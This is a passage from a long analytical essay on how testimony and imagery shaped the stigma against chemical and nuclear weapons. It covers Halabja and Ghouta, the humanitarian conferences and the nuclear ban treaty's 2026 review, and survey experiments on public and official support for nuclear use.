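The photographs probably mattered most at the Paris conference. Iraq's use of gas was the reason for the conference, and Halabja was the case that most people outside the region could picture. The delegates still did not name Iraq. Reagan's proposal also followed the August attacks, when tens of thousands of Kurds fled to Turkey and told Western reporters what had happened to them. Their testimony was more recent than the March photographs, and Iran had not arranged it.

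The other steps had strong causes of their own. As the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union, which owned most of the world's chemical weapons, had less use for them, and their old stocks were expensive and dangerous to keep. The Gulf War gave Western governments a selfish reason to want gas banned everywhere, since their own soldiers had faced an army that possessed it. These causes did not depend on the photographs from Halabja, so governments would probably have agreed on a convention during the 1990s anyway, though perhaps later or with less support. The photographs gave them a public reason to hurry and made it awkward to defend keeping the weapons.

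### Ghouta, 2013

Early on 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets filled with sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus in the Ghouta area. The American government counted 1,429 dead, though other estimates were several hundred. Residents and medical workers filmed rows of dead children and people struggling to breathe, and put the videos online within hours, without needing a foreign army to fly in journalists.

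Price (2013) observes in *The World's Red Line* that the gas provoked governments to act when more than 100,000 casualties of the war had not. President Obama, who had warned Syria in 2012 that using chemical weapons would cross a red line, threatened air strikes. Public horror at the gas did not lead to support for the strikes. The British parliament voted against taking part. Obama's administration showed senators a selection of the videos, but most Americans opposed an attack and Congress never voted on it. Russia then proposed that Syria, its ally, give up the weapons. Syria joined the convention in September, and by the following June international teams had removed the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared.

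As with Halabja, the pictures established that gas had killed civilians but did not settle who had used it. UN inspectors confirmed the sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to assign blame, and Syria and Russia accused the rebels. Governments had two advantages they had lacked in 1988: they could ask Syria to join an existing treaty with trained inspectors, and a powerful state was threatening to use force. The videos help explain why Obama felt he had to make that threat, but he had also committed himself a year earlier.

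That autumn, Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack was strengthening the taboo, since both sides denied using gas and the outcry was so wide. He was right about the immediate response. But Syrian government forces later dropped chlorine on rebel areas, and in April 2017 they killed dozens of people with sarin in the town of Khan Sheikhoun. President Trump said the attack on children had affected him deeply, and ordered missile strikes on a Syrian air base two days later. Pictures seem to have influenced a decision-maker in that case, though earlier pictures had not prevented the attack.

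### More destructive, but less disliked

If people condemned weapons in proportion to the harm they do, they would object far more to nuclear weapons than to gas. *The lesser evil* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2023) tested this in a survey experiment with 2,350 American and British citizens. Participants read about a war in which North Korea had invaded the South, and an American and British coalition was suffering heavy losses as it pushed into the North. Depending on the version, the coalition's commander then proposed to force a surrender with conventional bombing, a nuclear strike or a chemical strike. The researchers also varied the expected number of civilian deaths, from about 25,000 to 160,000, and gave some participants no figure.

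Of the participants who passed simple attention checks, 43 per cent approved of the conventional bombing, 21 per cent of the nuclear strike and 14 per cent of the chemical one. When asked to estimate civilian deaths themselves, they expected more from the nuclear strike than from the chemical one. The number of deaths in the scenario made no detectable difference to their approval.

Researchers looked for the reason in a follow-up survey of 596 people. Most thought nuclear and chemical weapons equally immoral, and those who saw a legal difference were more likely to think nuclear use the worse violation. The large differences were in which countries people associated with each weapon. More than twice as many people associated "rogue states" with chemical weapons as with nuclear weapons. Sixty per cent associated modern, powerful countries more closely with nuclear weapons, and only 6 per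 cent with chemical weapons.

The gap between 21 and 14 per cent is modest, and both countries in the survey own nuclear weapons and have given up chemical ones. Their citizens may have been excusing the weapons their governments keep. A later American experiment, *Too Brutal for War*, found the opposite order, with nuclear weapons less acceptable than chemical ones. Even so, the survey result fits Price's history, in which gas became a mark of uncivilised conduct long before Halabja. It also means evidence of a weapon's effects may not be enough to stigmatise it. People may accept that a weapon is more destructive and still find it more tolerable if they associate it with countries like their own.

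## The humanitarian conferences and the treaty banning nuclear weapons

By 2010, treaties banned biological weapons, chemical weapons, anti-personnel landmines and cluster bombs, but not nuclear weapons. Governments mostly discussed nuclear weapons as a matter of strategy, and the central question was whether fear of retaliation kept the peace. Nuclear-armed states had a great advantage in that discussion because they held the war plans and the intelligence.

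Between 2010 and 2017, a group of governments, relief organisations and campaigners asked what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether anyone could help them. Their effort became known as the humanitarian initiative. Doctors, aid workers, climate scientists and survivors knew more about these questions than most strategists. A government could also take part without deciding whether deterrence works, which helps explain why Norway, a NATO member, was willing to host the first conference.

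The International Committee of the Red Cross laid the groundwork for the humanitarian initiative on nuclear weapons. In April 2010 its president, Jakob Kellenberger, reminded diplomats in Geneva of Marcel Junod, a Red Cross doctor who had reached Hiroshima in September 1945. The Red Cross counts 270 of the city's 300 doctors and 1,654 of its 1,780 nurses among the dead and injured. Kellenberger warned that the world still had no adequate way to help the victims of such an attack. In May, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers and commits all other members not to acquire nuclear weapons, expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any nuclear use. The initiative's supporters cited that sentence for years because the nuclear powers had agreed to it.

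### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

Three conferences followed in less than two years.

| Conference | States attending | Nuclear-armed states present | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, Norway, March 2013 | 127 | India, Pakistan | Finding that nobody could help the victims adequately |
| Nayarit, Mexico, February 2014 | 146 | India, Pakistan | Mexican chair's call for a legally binding agreement |
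| Vienna, Austria, December 2014 | 158 | India, Pakistan, Britain, United States | Austrian pledge to "fill the legal gap" |

The Oslo conference concluded that no state or international body was likely to cope with the immediate emergency after a nuclear explosion, and that building the capacity to do so might be impossible. The explosion would destroy hospitals and kill their staff, and fallout would keep rescuers away. People with severe burns need weeks of specialist care, and even the United States has only about 2,000 beds in burn units. *An Illusion of Safety* (Borrie and Caughley, 2014), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, added that relief agencies might hesitate to send staff while another explosion seemed possible.

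Speakers also presented research on famine. In *Nuclear Famine*, the American physician Ira Helfand (2013) considered a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 Hiroshima-size bombs. Climate models suggested that burning cities would lift about five million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The soot would block sunlight, cool the surface and shorten growing seasons far from the war. Helfand warned that two billion people would be at risk of starvation. This figure was the number of people who already had too little food or lived in countries likely to run short, not a forecast of deaths.

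These results depend heavily on how much soot rises that high. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, modelled a similar war and found that much less soot would reach that height and the climate would change little. Other climate scientists replied that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel in the burning city. No government can settle the dispute by experiment, and campaigners were too confident in treating the famine estimates as established. The finding on medical care is firmer because it is based on hospital capacity, which can be counted.

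The third subject was accidents. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams, Pelopidas and Aghlani, 2014), published by the London institute Chatham House, identified 13 occasions since 1962 when nuclear weapons came close to being used, often through misread information. Defenders of deterrence can point out that the weapons were not used on any of them. The reply is that a small risk accumulates. If the chance of a nuclear explosion in any year is *p*, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

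1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If deterrence has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails at least once in 80 years is about 55 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it is about 8 per cent. Nobody knows the true annual figure, and it surely changes from year to year, so the argument shows only that deterrence has to work for as long as the weapons exist.

### What survivors added to the models

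Survivors spoke alongside the scientists. Japan's delegation at Oslo included Terumi Tanaka of Nihon Hidankyo. The Nayarit conference opened with testimony from survivors, including Yasuaki Yamashita, who had moved from Nagasaki to Mexico. In Vienna, people harmed by nuclear tests in Australia, the Marshall Islands and the United States described what had happened to their families.

Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 when the bomb struck Hiroshima and later settled in Canada, spoke at both Nayarit and Vienna. She often describes how her sister Ayako and Ayako's four-year-old son begged for water until they died. Her account, like Taniguchi's, cannot refute deterrence, but it does answer the question discussed at the conferences of whether victims of a nuclear explosion could be helped, because nobody was able to help Ayako or her son.

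The survivors could not speak from experience about famine on another continent or bombs many times more powerful than the one they had lived through. Models could estimate the effects of both, but a listener who doubted a model had no witness to question. At the conferences, testimony established that the harm was real, and models estimated the harm from wars that had not happened. However, an audience moved by Thurlow's testimony might trust the famine estimates more than the evidence justified.

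The models do not settle the argument over deterrence either, because a worse catastrophe also gives governments a stronger reason to avoid war. Justifying a ban from this evidence also requires believing that deterrence will eventually fail, and that a world without nuclear weapons would not suffer more frequent conventional wars or a rush to rearm in a crisis. The conferences examined the first belief through the record of accidents, but gave the second much less attention.

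### From a pledge to a treaty

At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria promised to seek ways to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". By the end of 2015, 127 states had endorsed the promise, by then called the Humanitarian Pledge.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition founded in Australia in 2007, had been pressing for a ban that could be adopted without the nuclear powers. Its model was the campaign against landmines, which had won a treaty in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. ICAN brought survivors to meetings, lobbied foreign ministries and argued that weapons are usually banned before they are eliminated, as poison gas was. It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, and Setsuko Thurlow, a Hiroshima survivor, accepted it with ICAN's director, Beatrice Fihn.

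Procedure also mattered, because NPT conferences work by consensus and any member can block a decision. In December 2016 supporters of a ban got the UN General Assembly to call a negotiating conference that could make decisions by vote. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies stayed away. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member present, voted against, and Singapore abstained.

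It is hard to say how many of those 122 votes testimony won. Most came from countries that had no nuclear weapons, did not rely on an ally's for protection, and had been demanding disarmament for decades. They were also angry that the nuclear powers had not kept their NPT promise to pursue disarmament. The conferences probably converted few of these governments, but they gave those that already agreed a common argument and a timetable, and made it harder for the nuclear powers to dismiss the subject as one for specialists.

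In the treaty's preamble, members say they are mindful of the "unacceptable suffering" of the hibakusha and of people affected by nuclear tests. The text uses the Japanese word, which is unusual recognition for a group of witnesses. Under Article 1, members may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and the ban on threats rules out nuclear deterrence. Members also may not host another country's nuclear weapons or help anyone do any of these things.

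Article 6 requires each member to provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction who have been harmed by nuclear weapons, and to support their social and economic inclusion. Members must also take steps to clean up contaminated land they control. Article 7 requires members that are able to help to assist affected members, and gives any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons a particular responsibility to do so.

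A weakness of this arrangement is that the main duty falls on the countries where the victims live, and none of the states that conducted the tests has joined the treaty. *Akahata*, the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, reports that in December 2026 the party's leader, Tomoko Tamura, warned the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, that compensation and clean-up must not absolve the countries that carried out the tests.

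### The first review, New York, 2026

The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, 90 days after the fiftieth ratification. It had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first Review Conference opened at UN headquarters on 30 November 2026, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they are a majority of the world's countries, but only the parties, a minority, have so far accepted the treaty's full obligations.

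Thurlow, now 94, told the opening session that nuclear powers were keeping the world "as their hostage" and called deterrence "utter insanity, illusion and delusion", according to Jiji Press's *Hibakusha Calls for Continued Efforts for N-Arms Abolition* (2026). Her language was far more direct than that of the 2013 and 2014 conferences, whose organisers tried to avoid a debate about strategy. The next day Jiro Hamasumi, Hidankyo's secretary-general, told delegates that humanity stood at a "critical crossroads". Jiji Press's *Hidankyo Official Urges Action for Nuke Abolition* (2026) gives his age as 80, so he was born after the bombing. He spoke as a survivor because Japan recognises people exposed in the womb as survivors.

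Much of the practical work concerned a trust fund to help victims and clean up test sites. Kazakhstan and Kiribati have led the effort, as Qazinform's *Kazakhstan reaffirms nuclear disarmament commitment at first TPNW review conference* describes. The Soviet Union tested nuclear bombs in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States tested some of theirs in Kiribati. UN officials told Voice of America's Korean service on 3 December that even if members decided to create the fund, they would need months to agree on its rules. They could not yet say whether survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki living in South Korea, which has not joined the treaty, would qualify.

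Members also have to work out how inspectors would confirm that a nuclear state had dismantled its arsenal if one joined. In a newsletter written before the conference, the Japanese ICAN campaigner Kawasaki (2026) lists this among the main unfinished tasks. The treaty's group of scientific advisers was due to get new members and a redefined role.

The conference's president, the South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo, said on 3 December that a political declaration was due for adoption the next day. Bích Hồng reports in *Chủ tịch Hội nghị TPNW cảnh báo rủi ro* that he expected it to reaffirm the focus on humanitarian consequences and to cover help for test victims, research on the effects of nuclear war, and nuclear risks linked to artificial intelligence. Members use such declarations to tell other governments what they think, but the declarations do not bind anyone outside the treaty.

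### Japan's absence

Japan did not attend, even as an observer. Thurlow said the Japanese government "has a special responsibility" to pass on the survivors' experience and had left her with "nothing but disappointment and anger", according to Jiji Press's *A-Bomb Survivor Angry over Japan's Absence from N-Arms Ban Talks* (2026). She was also distressed by talk of revising Japan's three principles of not possessing nuclear weapons, making them or allowing them into the country.

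That same week, the General Assembly adopted Japan's resolution calling for the abolition of nuclear weapons, as it had every year for more than three decades. Jiji Press's *U.N. Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* reports 148 votes in favour. China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Israel voted against it, as did South Africa, which was presiding over the ban treaty's conference. The United States and France abstained. Japan can sponsor such an appeal without giving up American nuclear protection, but joining the treaty would oblige it to stop encouraging anyone to threaten nuclear use on its behalf.

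The Japanese public seems to take a different view. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) reports a survey experiment with 1,333 people. About 75 per cent favoured joining the treaty, and fewer than one in five opposed it. Some participants first received arguments against the treaty, or information about what other people thought of it, but neither turned the majority against joining.

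The result is a problem for the view that testimony influences policy through public opinion. Survivors have spoken in Japan for seventy years and most people there support the treaty, but the government still will not send an observer. People can support a treaty in a survey without voting on the issue, and Japanese governments worry about Chinese and North Korean weapons. The survey also did not test whether testimony caused the support.

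American support for joining the treaty was easier to weaken than Japanese support. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) reports an experiment with 1,219 Americans, which found that the US government's arguments against the treaty could erode support, as could information about other people's opposition. Japanese opinion may be more resistant because Japan teaches about and commemorates the bombings, but the two countries differ in many other ways, and neither experiment can isolate that cause.

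### The older treaty stalls

Six months before the New York meeting, the NPT's own review conference failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The four weeks of talks ended on 22 May 2026. Jiji Press's *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes that members last agreed on a final document in 2010, the one that contained the sentence about humanitarian consequences.

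Negotiators had tried to save the text by weakening it. They removed a reference to Iran's non-compliance with its obligations, concern about North Korea's weapons, and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, which had limited the two largest arsenals until it expired in February. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) describes these cuts and reports that the exact reason for the failure was not yet known.

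Jiji Press attributes the breakdown to disagreement over disarmament, while Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and argues that such conferences should not focus on regional disputes. He may be right about the immediate obstacle, but an agreement with every disputed sentence removed would have committed the nuclear powers to very little.

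NPT conferences bring together 191 countries, including five nuclear powers and most of their allies, and need all of them to agree. TPNW members agree more easily because the governments that disagree most have not joined, so ease of agreement is not a fair test of which treaty works. The NPT still supports inspections that make it harder to build a bomb in secret, and TPNW members insist that their treaty complements it.

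### Can a ban work without the states that have the bomb?

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the TPNW (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks*, 2026). On the day it was adopted, the United States, Britain and France declared that they never intended to join. The nine held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian. This is far below the peak of the 1980s, but Khalilur Rahman, president of the General Assembly, told the review conference that the total was expected to grow. New START has expired, leaving the American and Russian strategic arsenals without treaty limits for the first time since 1972.

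ICAN answers that a ban can influence the people and institutions that nuclear states depend on. Companies that build missiles need investors, and nuclear powers need allies to host weapons and share in planning. Stigma could make both investors and allies less willing to help, even if no nuclear state ever signs. The United States took this possibility seriously. In October 2016 it sent NATO allies a paper urging them to vote against negotiations, arguing that a ban could interfere with nuclear planning, basing and the movement of ships and aircraft. Like Dulles's complaints about public opinion, this worry is stronger evidence because it came from an opponent, though the paper was also meant to frighten allies into voting no.

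There is some evidence for the financial effect. In January 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons, citing changes in society and internationally. The Netherlands had voted against the treaty six months earlier. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, European governments pressed investors to finance rearmament, and in 2025 Allianz Global Investors, a large German asset manager, loosened its restrictions on arms companies, including those on some nuclear weapons work.

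Allies have become less receptive too. Germany, Norway and Belgium observed the treaty's first two meetings, in 2022 and 2023, but not the third, in 2025. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017 but never signed it, and joined NATO in 2024. Mabhongo argues that relying on another country's nuclear weapons "increases the risks of proliferation", in Jiji Press's *Chair of Nuke Ban Treaty Review Demands Political Leadership*. Governments near Russia have mostly concluded the opposite, because they recently saw it invade a neighbour that had no nuclear protection.

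The treaty's legal effect is the slowest and hardest to judge. The nuclear powers have objected to the treaty from the start, partly to prevent its rules from becoming customary law that might bind them even if they never join. The precedent of cluster bombs suggests that a treaty can put some pressure on countries that stay out of it. The United States never joined the 2008 convention against cluster bombs, yet its last manufacturer, Textron, stopped making them in 2016 as orders fell and political objections grew. In 2023, however, the American government sent thousands from its old stocks to Ukraine, which was running short of shells.

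## Survey experiments: does vivid information reduce support for nuclear use?

Campaigners for the ban treaty assumed that people who understood what nuclear weapons do would be less willing to see them used. Political scientists have tested that assumption on the public with survey experiments. Researchers randomly assign participants slightly different versions of a short account of an imaginary war, then ask what they think the government should do. The groups reading each version should be alike on average in age, politics and attitude to war. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must be the reason.

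In an experiment, researchers can change the description of the victims and leave everything else the same. They can't do this with historical events. The *Life* photographs and the first hydrogen bomb both date from 1952, so nobody can observe the effect of the photographs without the bomb.

Researchers often ask participants which option they would choose and whether they would approve if the president ordered a nuclear strike. The answers to these two questions can differ widely. The approval question is the better guide to whether public opinion would restrain a president.

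### What Americans said they would accept

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Participants became far more willing to use them when a nuclear strike had a better chance than a conventional one of destroying an important target. Those who still objected seemed mainly to fear that other states might follow the example and attack the United States or its allies. These findings fit Paul's tradition of non-use better than Tannenwald's taboo.

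In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, two of the same researchers, Sagan and Valentino (2017), used a scenario that resembled the American decision to bomb Hiroshima in 1945. They asked Americans to imagine that Iran had started a war and killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president could invade, which would probably kill another 20,000 Americans, or bomb the city of Mashhad, deliberately killing civilians to shock the Iranian government into surrender. In one version conventional bombs would kill 100,000 people. In the others a nuclear attack would kill either 100,000 or two million.

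*Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, in The National Interest, reports that 67 per cent of respondents preferred a conventional bombing over an invasion when the bombing would kill 100,000 Iranians, and 55.6 per cent preferred a nuclear attack with the same death toll. The gap of about 11 points is a rough measure of how much people disliked the nuclear weapon itself, though a majority still preferred using it to invading.

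The death toll affected their approval even less. Sagan said in a talk at Harvard that about 60 per cent approved of the nuclear attack when it killed 100,000 civilians, and almost as many when it killed two million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). This looks like psychic numbing, the weakening of feeling as the number of victims grows. Stanford News (2017) reports that Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to back the attack.

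Some of this support arose because respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike and an invasion. In another version, the researchers added a peace deal that would leave Iran's supreme leader as a spiritual figure without political power, immune from prosecution for war crimes. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* reports that 41.1 per cent took the deal and 40.3 per cent still preferred the nuclear strike, which no longer had majority support.

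In *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (2024), Schwartz ran three experiments in the United States and one in India, varying which country used nuclear weapons. Participants were no less likely to approve of a nuclear strike by an ally or partner than of one by their own government. Support for nuclear use ranged from 37 to 54 per cent, according to Lawfare, though none of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. American officials in the 1950s expected that using the bomb would alienate their allies. Schwartz's results suggest that it might not alienate the allies' citizens, although governments may react differently from survey participants.

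### Describing what happens to people

The Iran scenario gave the number of people who would die but little detail about how. Koch and Wells, in *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?*, suspected that many Americans misunderstood how nuclear weapons kill. One participant chose a nuclear strike over cruise missiles, which they thought would leave people to linger, because "I would rather people not suffer." Official reassurance about nuclear deaths goes back to November 1945, when General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, told a Senate committee that radiation was a pleasant way to die.

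In 2018 Koch and Wells asked a representative sample of Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a nuclear weapons facility in an enemy country that might one day threaten the United States. Some participants received no description of the aftermath, some read about the damage to buildings and the surrounding environment, and others read about what would happen to civilians. The descriptions covered both kinds of weapon so that participants could compare them.

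Among participants who read no description of the civilians, 22 per cent chose the nuclear strike, compared with 14 per cent of those who read one. More people in both groups would approve of the strike if the president ordered it, but the description reduced approval much more, from 67 per cent to 35 per cent. Losing majority approval matters more politically than the eight-point fall in the share who would choose the strike themselves.

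The people who read about civilian suffering also felt more sympathy for the victims. According to a summary of the full study by War Prevention Initiative, a peace organisation, greater sympathy went with less willingness to hold civilians responsible for their government's actions. This could plausibly explain how a description changes opinion, since people more easily accept the deaths of those who seem to deserve them. Republicans were more likely than others to blame the civilians and to support the president.

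Sympathy was only part of the explanation, because the descriptions also made participants think about what such an attack would do to them and their country. In a separate experiment, Koch and Wells told participants about the risk of nuclear retaliation, which also reduced support. Fear of fallout had a similar effect in the 1950s. Koch and Wells conclude that Americans have a tradition of non-use rather than a taboo, and that even the tradition is fragile without vivid information.

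Their experiment does not show why the description worked. It gave people new facts in a form likely to upset them. If people changed their minds because they learned that radiation injuries are painful, a dry paragraph from a doctor might do as well as a survivor's testimony. The War Prevention Initiative recommends vivid descriptions to campaigners, many of whom worry that frightening material makes an audience stop listening. The results are encouraging on that point, but people who have agreed to take a survey will usually keep reading material they could skip elsewhere.

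Reminding people of norms can also lower support. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery returned to the Iran scenario in 2020 and reminded participants of the ethical and legal norms against targeting civilians, support for bombing the city fell. But those norms protect civilians from any weapon, so they give people much less reason to reject a small nuclear strike on an isolated military base.

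### When somebody answers back

In most of these experiments, participants heard only one side before giving their opinion. But a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons would answer the arguments against it. Sagan and Valentino (2025), in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, therefore tested arguments against nuclear use together with replies to them. They argue that a message reduces support only if it tells people something they had not already taken into account, bears on what they care about, and keeps its effect after they hear a strong reply.

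They tried messages about the legality of nuclear use, the military effectiveness of the weapons and the precedent that an American strike would set. Most had only "modest and reversible effects". The exception was the warning that America's enemies would be more likely to use nuclear weapons in future, which reduced support most and still had an effect after participants had read the counterarguments. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account from the Stanford centre that Sagan co-directs, says that legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects.

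The warning about precedent probably lasts because it concerns the listener's own safety. It is also hard to rebut, since nobody can promise what other governments will do after seeing the United States use the bomb. George Ball made the same argument to his colleagues in 1964. Press and colleagues found in 2013 that it was the public's main objection, so the later result is consistent with earlier evidence.

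This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on horror alone. Supporters of nuclear use can respond to an account of burned civilians by saying that the alternative would kill American soldiers, which is essentially what Henry Stimson argued in 1947. They can make the soldiers vivid too, with names and photographs. Koch and Wells showed that a vivid description can change opinion when nobody replies to it. It is uncertain whether a change of that size would survive a reply, and what happened to the other moral arguments suggests it may not.

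Horror may still help the argument about precedent, because people have to believe that a nuclear attack on their own city would be dreadful before they will give up an advantage to make one less likely. A survivor can tell them what such an attack is like. Koch and Wells tested the suffering of civilians and the risk of retaliation in separate experiments, so their results cannot show whether combining the two has a stronger effect.

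### The weapon or the number of dead?

Participants in the Iran experiment hardly distinguished 100,000 deaths from two million, but in another experiment, reported in *Too Brutal for War* (March 2026), casualties mattered more than anything else. The paper surveyed 1,046 American adults in January 2023. In its hypothetical scenario, Japan was at war with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and the US military was considering an attack on a factory that made weapons for enemy warships.

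This was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers choose each option's features at random. A strike could use cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It could have a 95 or 65 per cent chance of success, and it could kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Each participant judged ten pairs of strikes, for a total of 20,920 strikes across all participants. With so many combinations, the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices when the others stayed the same.

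Larger death tolls reduced support more than any other feature did. The researchers described the tolls with phrases like "some" and "a massive amount" instead of exact figures, partly because precise casualty numbers can cause psychic numbing. Participants also saw their options side by side, which made the tolls easy to compare, whereas each participant in the Iran experiment saw only one death toll. People may care more about the scale of a massacre when they can compare it with a smaller one than when they see a single large number.

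The type of weapon mattered too, even when casualties and the chance of success were the same. Participants liked cyber attacks best and nuclear strikes least, with nuclear weapons slightly below chemical and biological ones. They chose the nuclear strike in 32.7 per cent of the pairings that included one, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if weapon type made no difference. When the choice was between a nuclear strike that was likely to succeed and a non-nuclear one with poorer odds, 76 per cent chose the non-nuclear strike. In 2013, by contrast, participants had preferred the more effective nuclear option.

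The newer experiment found a clear aversion to nuclear weapons, which is better news for the taboo, but a good deal of that aversion could be fear of retaliation. China and Russia can retaliate with nuclear weapons, while Iran in the earlier scenario could not, so participants may have rejected the nuclear option because it was the most likely to bring a nuclear reply. They also had several alternatives, whereas earlier experiments had often offered only one.

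### Do officials follow the public?

Public opinion can restrain a nuclear strike only if it affects the people who would order one or advise on it. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran parallel experiments on the American public and a group of American military officers and strategists. The officers and strategists were much more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. Members of the public who knew a lot about nuclear weapons, or cared strongly about the issue, answered more like the officers and strategists.

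That fits Koch and Wells's view that ignorance makes nuclear use easier to accept. But Logan could not randomly assign how much people knew, whereas Koch and Wells randomly assigned the descriptions people read. People who already dislike nuclear weapons may simply read more about them.

Smetana and colleagues tested directly whether public opinion sways people in government. Between October 2024 and January 2025 they questioned 103 members of the British parliament, as well as 406 British and 420 American government employees in policy roles. Participants imagined being national security advisers. In the scenario, the president or prime minister had publicly threatened a nuclear response, but Iran had then attacked American or British bases with missiles and nerve agents, killing at least 4,700 troops and 6,100 local civilians. A few nuclear missiles would have a high chance of destroying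 Iran's chemical weapons, while a large conventional strike would have a moderate chance but do less damage to the surrounding area.

Participants also saw an invented opinion poll. In one version 81 per cent of the public supported a nuclear response, and in the other 81 per cent opposed it.

| Group | Would advise a nuclear strike: public opposed | Public in favour | Thought their leader would prefer one: public opposed | Public in favour |
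|---|---|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% | 57% | 48% | 67% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% | 37% | 59% |
| British parliamentarians | 19% | 35% | 23% | 36% |

Public support raised the share who would advise a nuclear strike by 16 to 23 points. The result for parliamentarians just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, probably because the sample was small, as the researchers suggest. With about fifty people in each group, a 16-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 17 points.

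The poll mattered less in a second scenario, in which North Korea struck first, attacking an American or British fleet and the port of Busan with two nuclear missiles. Public support for retaliation raised the share who would advise it by only 9 to 11 points, and the effect was statistically significant only among British government employees. In a third scenario, Pakistan had used nuclear weapons against Indian troops. All three groups thought Indian retaliation more likely, by 13 to 25 points, when they read that the Indian public wanted it. They seem to have expected a foreign government to listen to its public more than their own would.

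These results give some support to the idea that changes in public opinion can influence decision-makers. They also mean that a public demanding revenge could push officials towards using nuclear weapons, so campaigners cannot assume that public pressure will favour restraint, particularly in the first days after thousands of soldiers have died. The poll in the experiment measured only domestic opinion, whereas American officials during the Korean and Vietnam wars also worried about opinion abroad.

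The participants also differed from the people they were imitating. The researchers recruited the government employees through an online survey platform, and few are likely ever to advise a president. A third of the Americans would have recommended a nuclear strike even against public opposition, which is hard to reconcile with the reluctance of Logan's officers and strategists. We can only guess how public opinion would affect the few people involved in a real decision.

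### The missing experiment with survivors

No published randomised experiment appears to have tested how real hibakusha testimony, or photographs of the victims, affects support for nuclear use. The vivid texts in Koch and Wells's study described what would happen to the people of an unnamed country and included no real victims or survivors.

The closest study is of Hibakusha Stories, an American organisation that brings survivors into contact with high school students. Takashi (2018), in *How have A-bomb survivors' testimonies influenced American high school students?*, observed its work in 2014 and 2015 and analysed survey answers from 1,014 students. Unlike experiments that use an invented war, the study examined real encounters. But to measure what a survivor's testimony adds, researchers would need to compare these students with similar ones who had heard the same facts from a historian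 or a doctor. They would also need to survey both groups again months later, after the students had heard opposing arguments.

A survey experiment usually measures the effect of a single exposure, minutes after it happens, whereas survivors have spent decades repeating their accounts to schools, courts and diplomats. The experiments might overstate the effect of testimony if people forget it by the next day, or understate it if the effect builds up over years. The Ikeda Center, which runs peace education programmes, found no specific evidence in its own survey for one way of teaching about disarmament, but suggested that sustained contact could have more influence. Many people it spoke to thought nuclear weapons were dangerous but did not believe governments would ever abolish them.

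Most of the evidence is also American, though people elsewhere are not always less supportive of nuclear use. Schwartz notes that majorities in Britain, France and Israel would largely accept nuclear strikes under the same conditions as Americans, though Smetana and colleagues cite evidence that support is lower in Britain than in France, Israel or the United States. Russians were more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than a conventional one in an imagined war with NATO. A later experiment, described in Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication*, found that Russian opinion remained stable after the invasion of Ukraine despite the government's nuclear threats.

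Japan is the exception. In a 2018 experiment by David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko, 85 per cent of Japanese participants would not support an American nuclear strike on North Korea, even after a North Korean nuclear attack on Japan. Seventy years of survivor testimony could explain this opposition, but so could Japan's position, close to North Korea and downwind of a nuclear war there.

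## Why one named victim can move people more than a large number

Michiko Murata, who wants survivors' written records preserved, shares many charities' belief that one person's words persuade people better than statistics do. Psychologists have proposed three mechanisms that might explain why.

The identifiable victim effect is the claimed tendency to give more help to one named person than to a group described only by statistics. Psychic numbing means that a thousand deaths do not feel ten times as bad as a hundred. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

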